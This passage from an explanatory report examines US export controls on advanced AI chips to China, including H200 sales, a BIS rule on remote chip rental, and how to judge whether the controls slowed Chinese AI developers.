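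Officials hoped that selling China an older chip would slow its push to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Khan and Flynn had proposed something close to this in 2020, and Sullivan had rejected this sliding-scale approach in 2022. Trump went further in November 2026, suggesting that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

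By then Beijing, not Washington, was holding up sales. The United States had approved ten Chinese buyers of the H200 by May, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips*. About 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper-generation chips, including the H20 and H200, to China, although American rules allowed licensed sales. It did not explain why.

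The day before, BIS had restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give these companies access to more than 12 million points of processing power, on the same scale as the limit of 4,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. Data centres that already sell such access have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies.

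At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s could train DeepSeek-R1 in about five months but would need more than 50 years to train Grok 4. A Chinese company willing to wait can still rent enough chips in one place to repeat the work of early 2025, but not enough for anything near the largest training runs since then. This version of the controls, which arrived four years late, came closer than any earlier one to what the 2022 reasoning required.

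### Judging what the controls changed

A seven-month gap could exist whether the controls slowed Chinese developers a great deal, had no effect, or even helped them, and there is no way to observe what would have happened if China had kept buying A100s. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might have been just as far behind because American companies had more money and had started earlier. The controls may also have pushed DeepSeek and Moonshot to find efficient methods sooner.

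Factors other than chip controls affected the lead in both directions. According to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, China's own regulators held back its first public chatbots until August 2023. That delay slowed Chinese companies, while distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helped them catch up. A follower also saves compute by knowing which ideas have already worked.

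Internal records from Chinese companies would be better evidence. Counts of each company's accelerators, including rented ones, would show how much compute the controls took away, and lists of the experiments and training runs that engineers postponed for lack of chips would show what work was delayed. Without such records, researchers could compare Chinese companies that used chips in different places. If chips matter as much as the officials believed, companies that rented heavily in Malaysia or Singapore should lose ground after the new rule to Chinese rivals that mostly used chips at home. Comparing companies within China would remove many of the differences between China and the United States, but it would still have to account for how good each company's researchers are.

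Beijing's refusals will make any such test harder to interpret. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong, running together at 40% of their top speed, could do the computation used to train Grok 4 in under four weeks. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, part of the reason may be that China turned down compute it had been allowed to buy.
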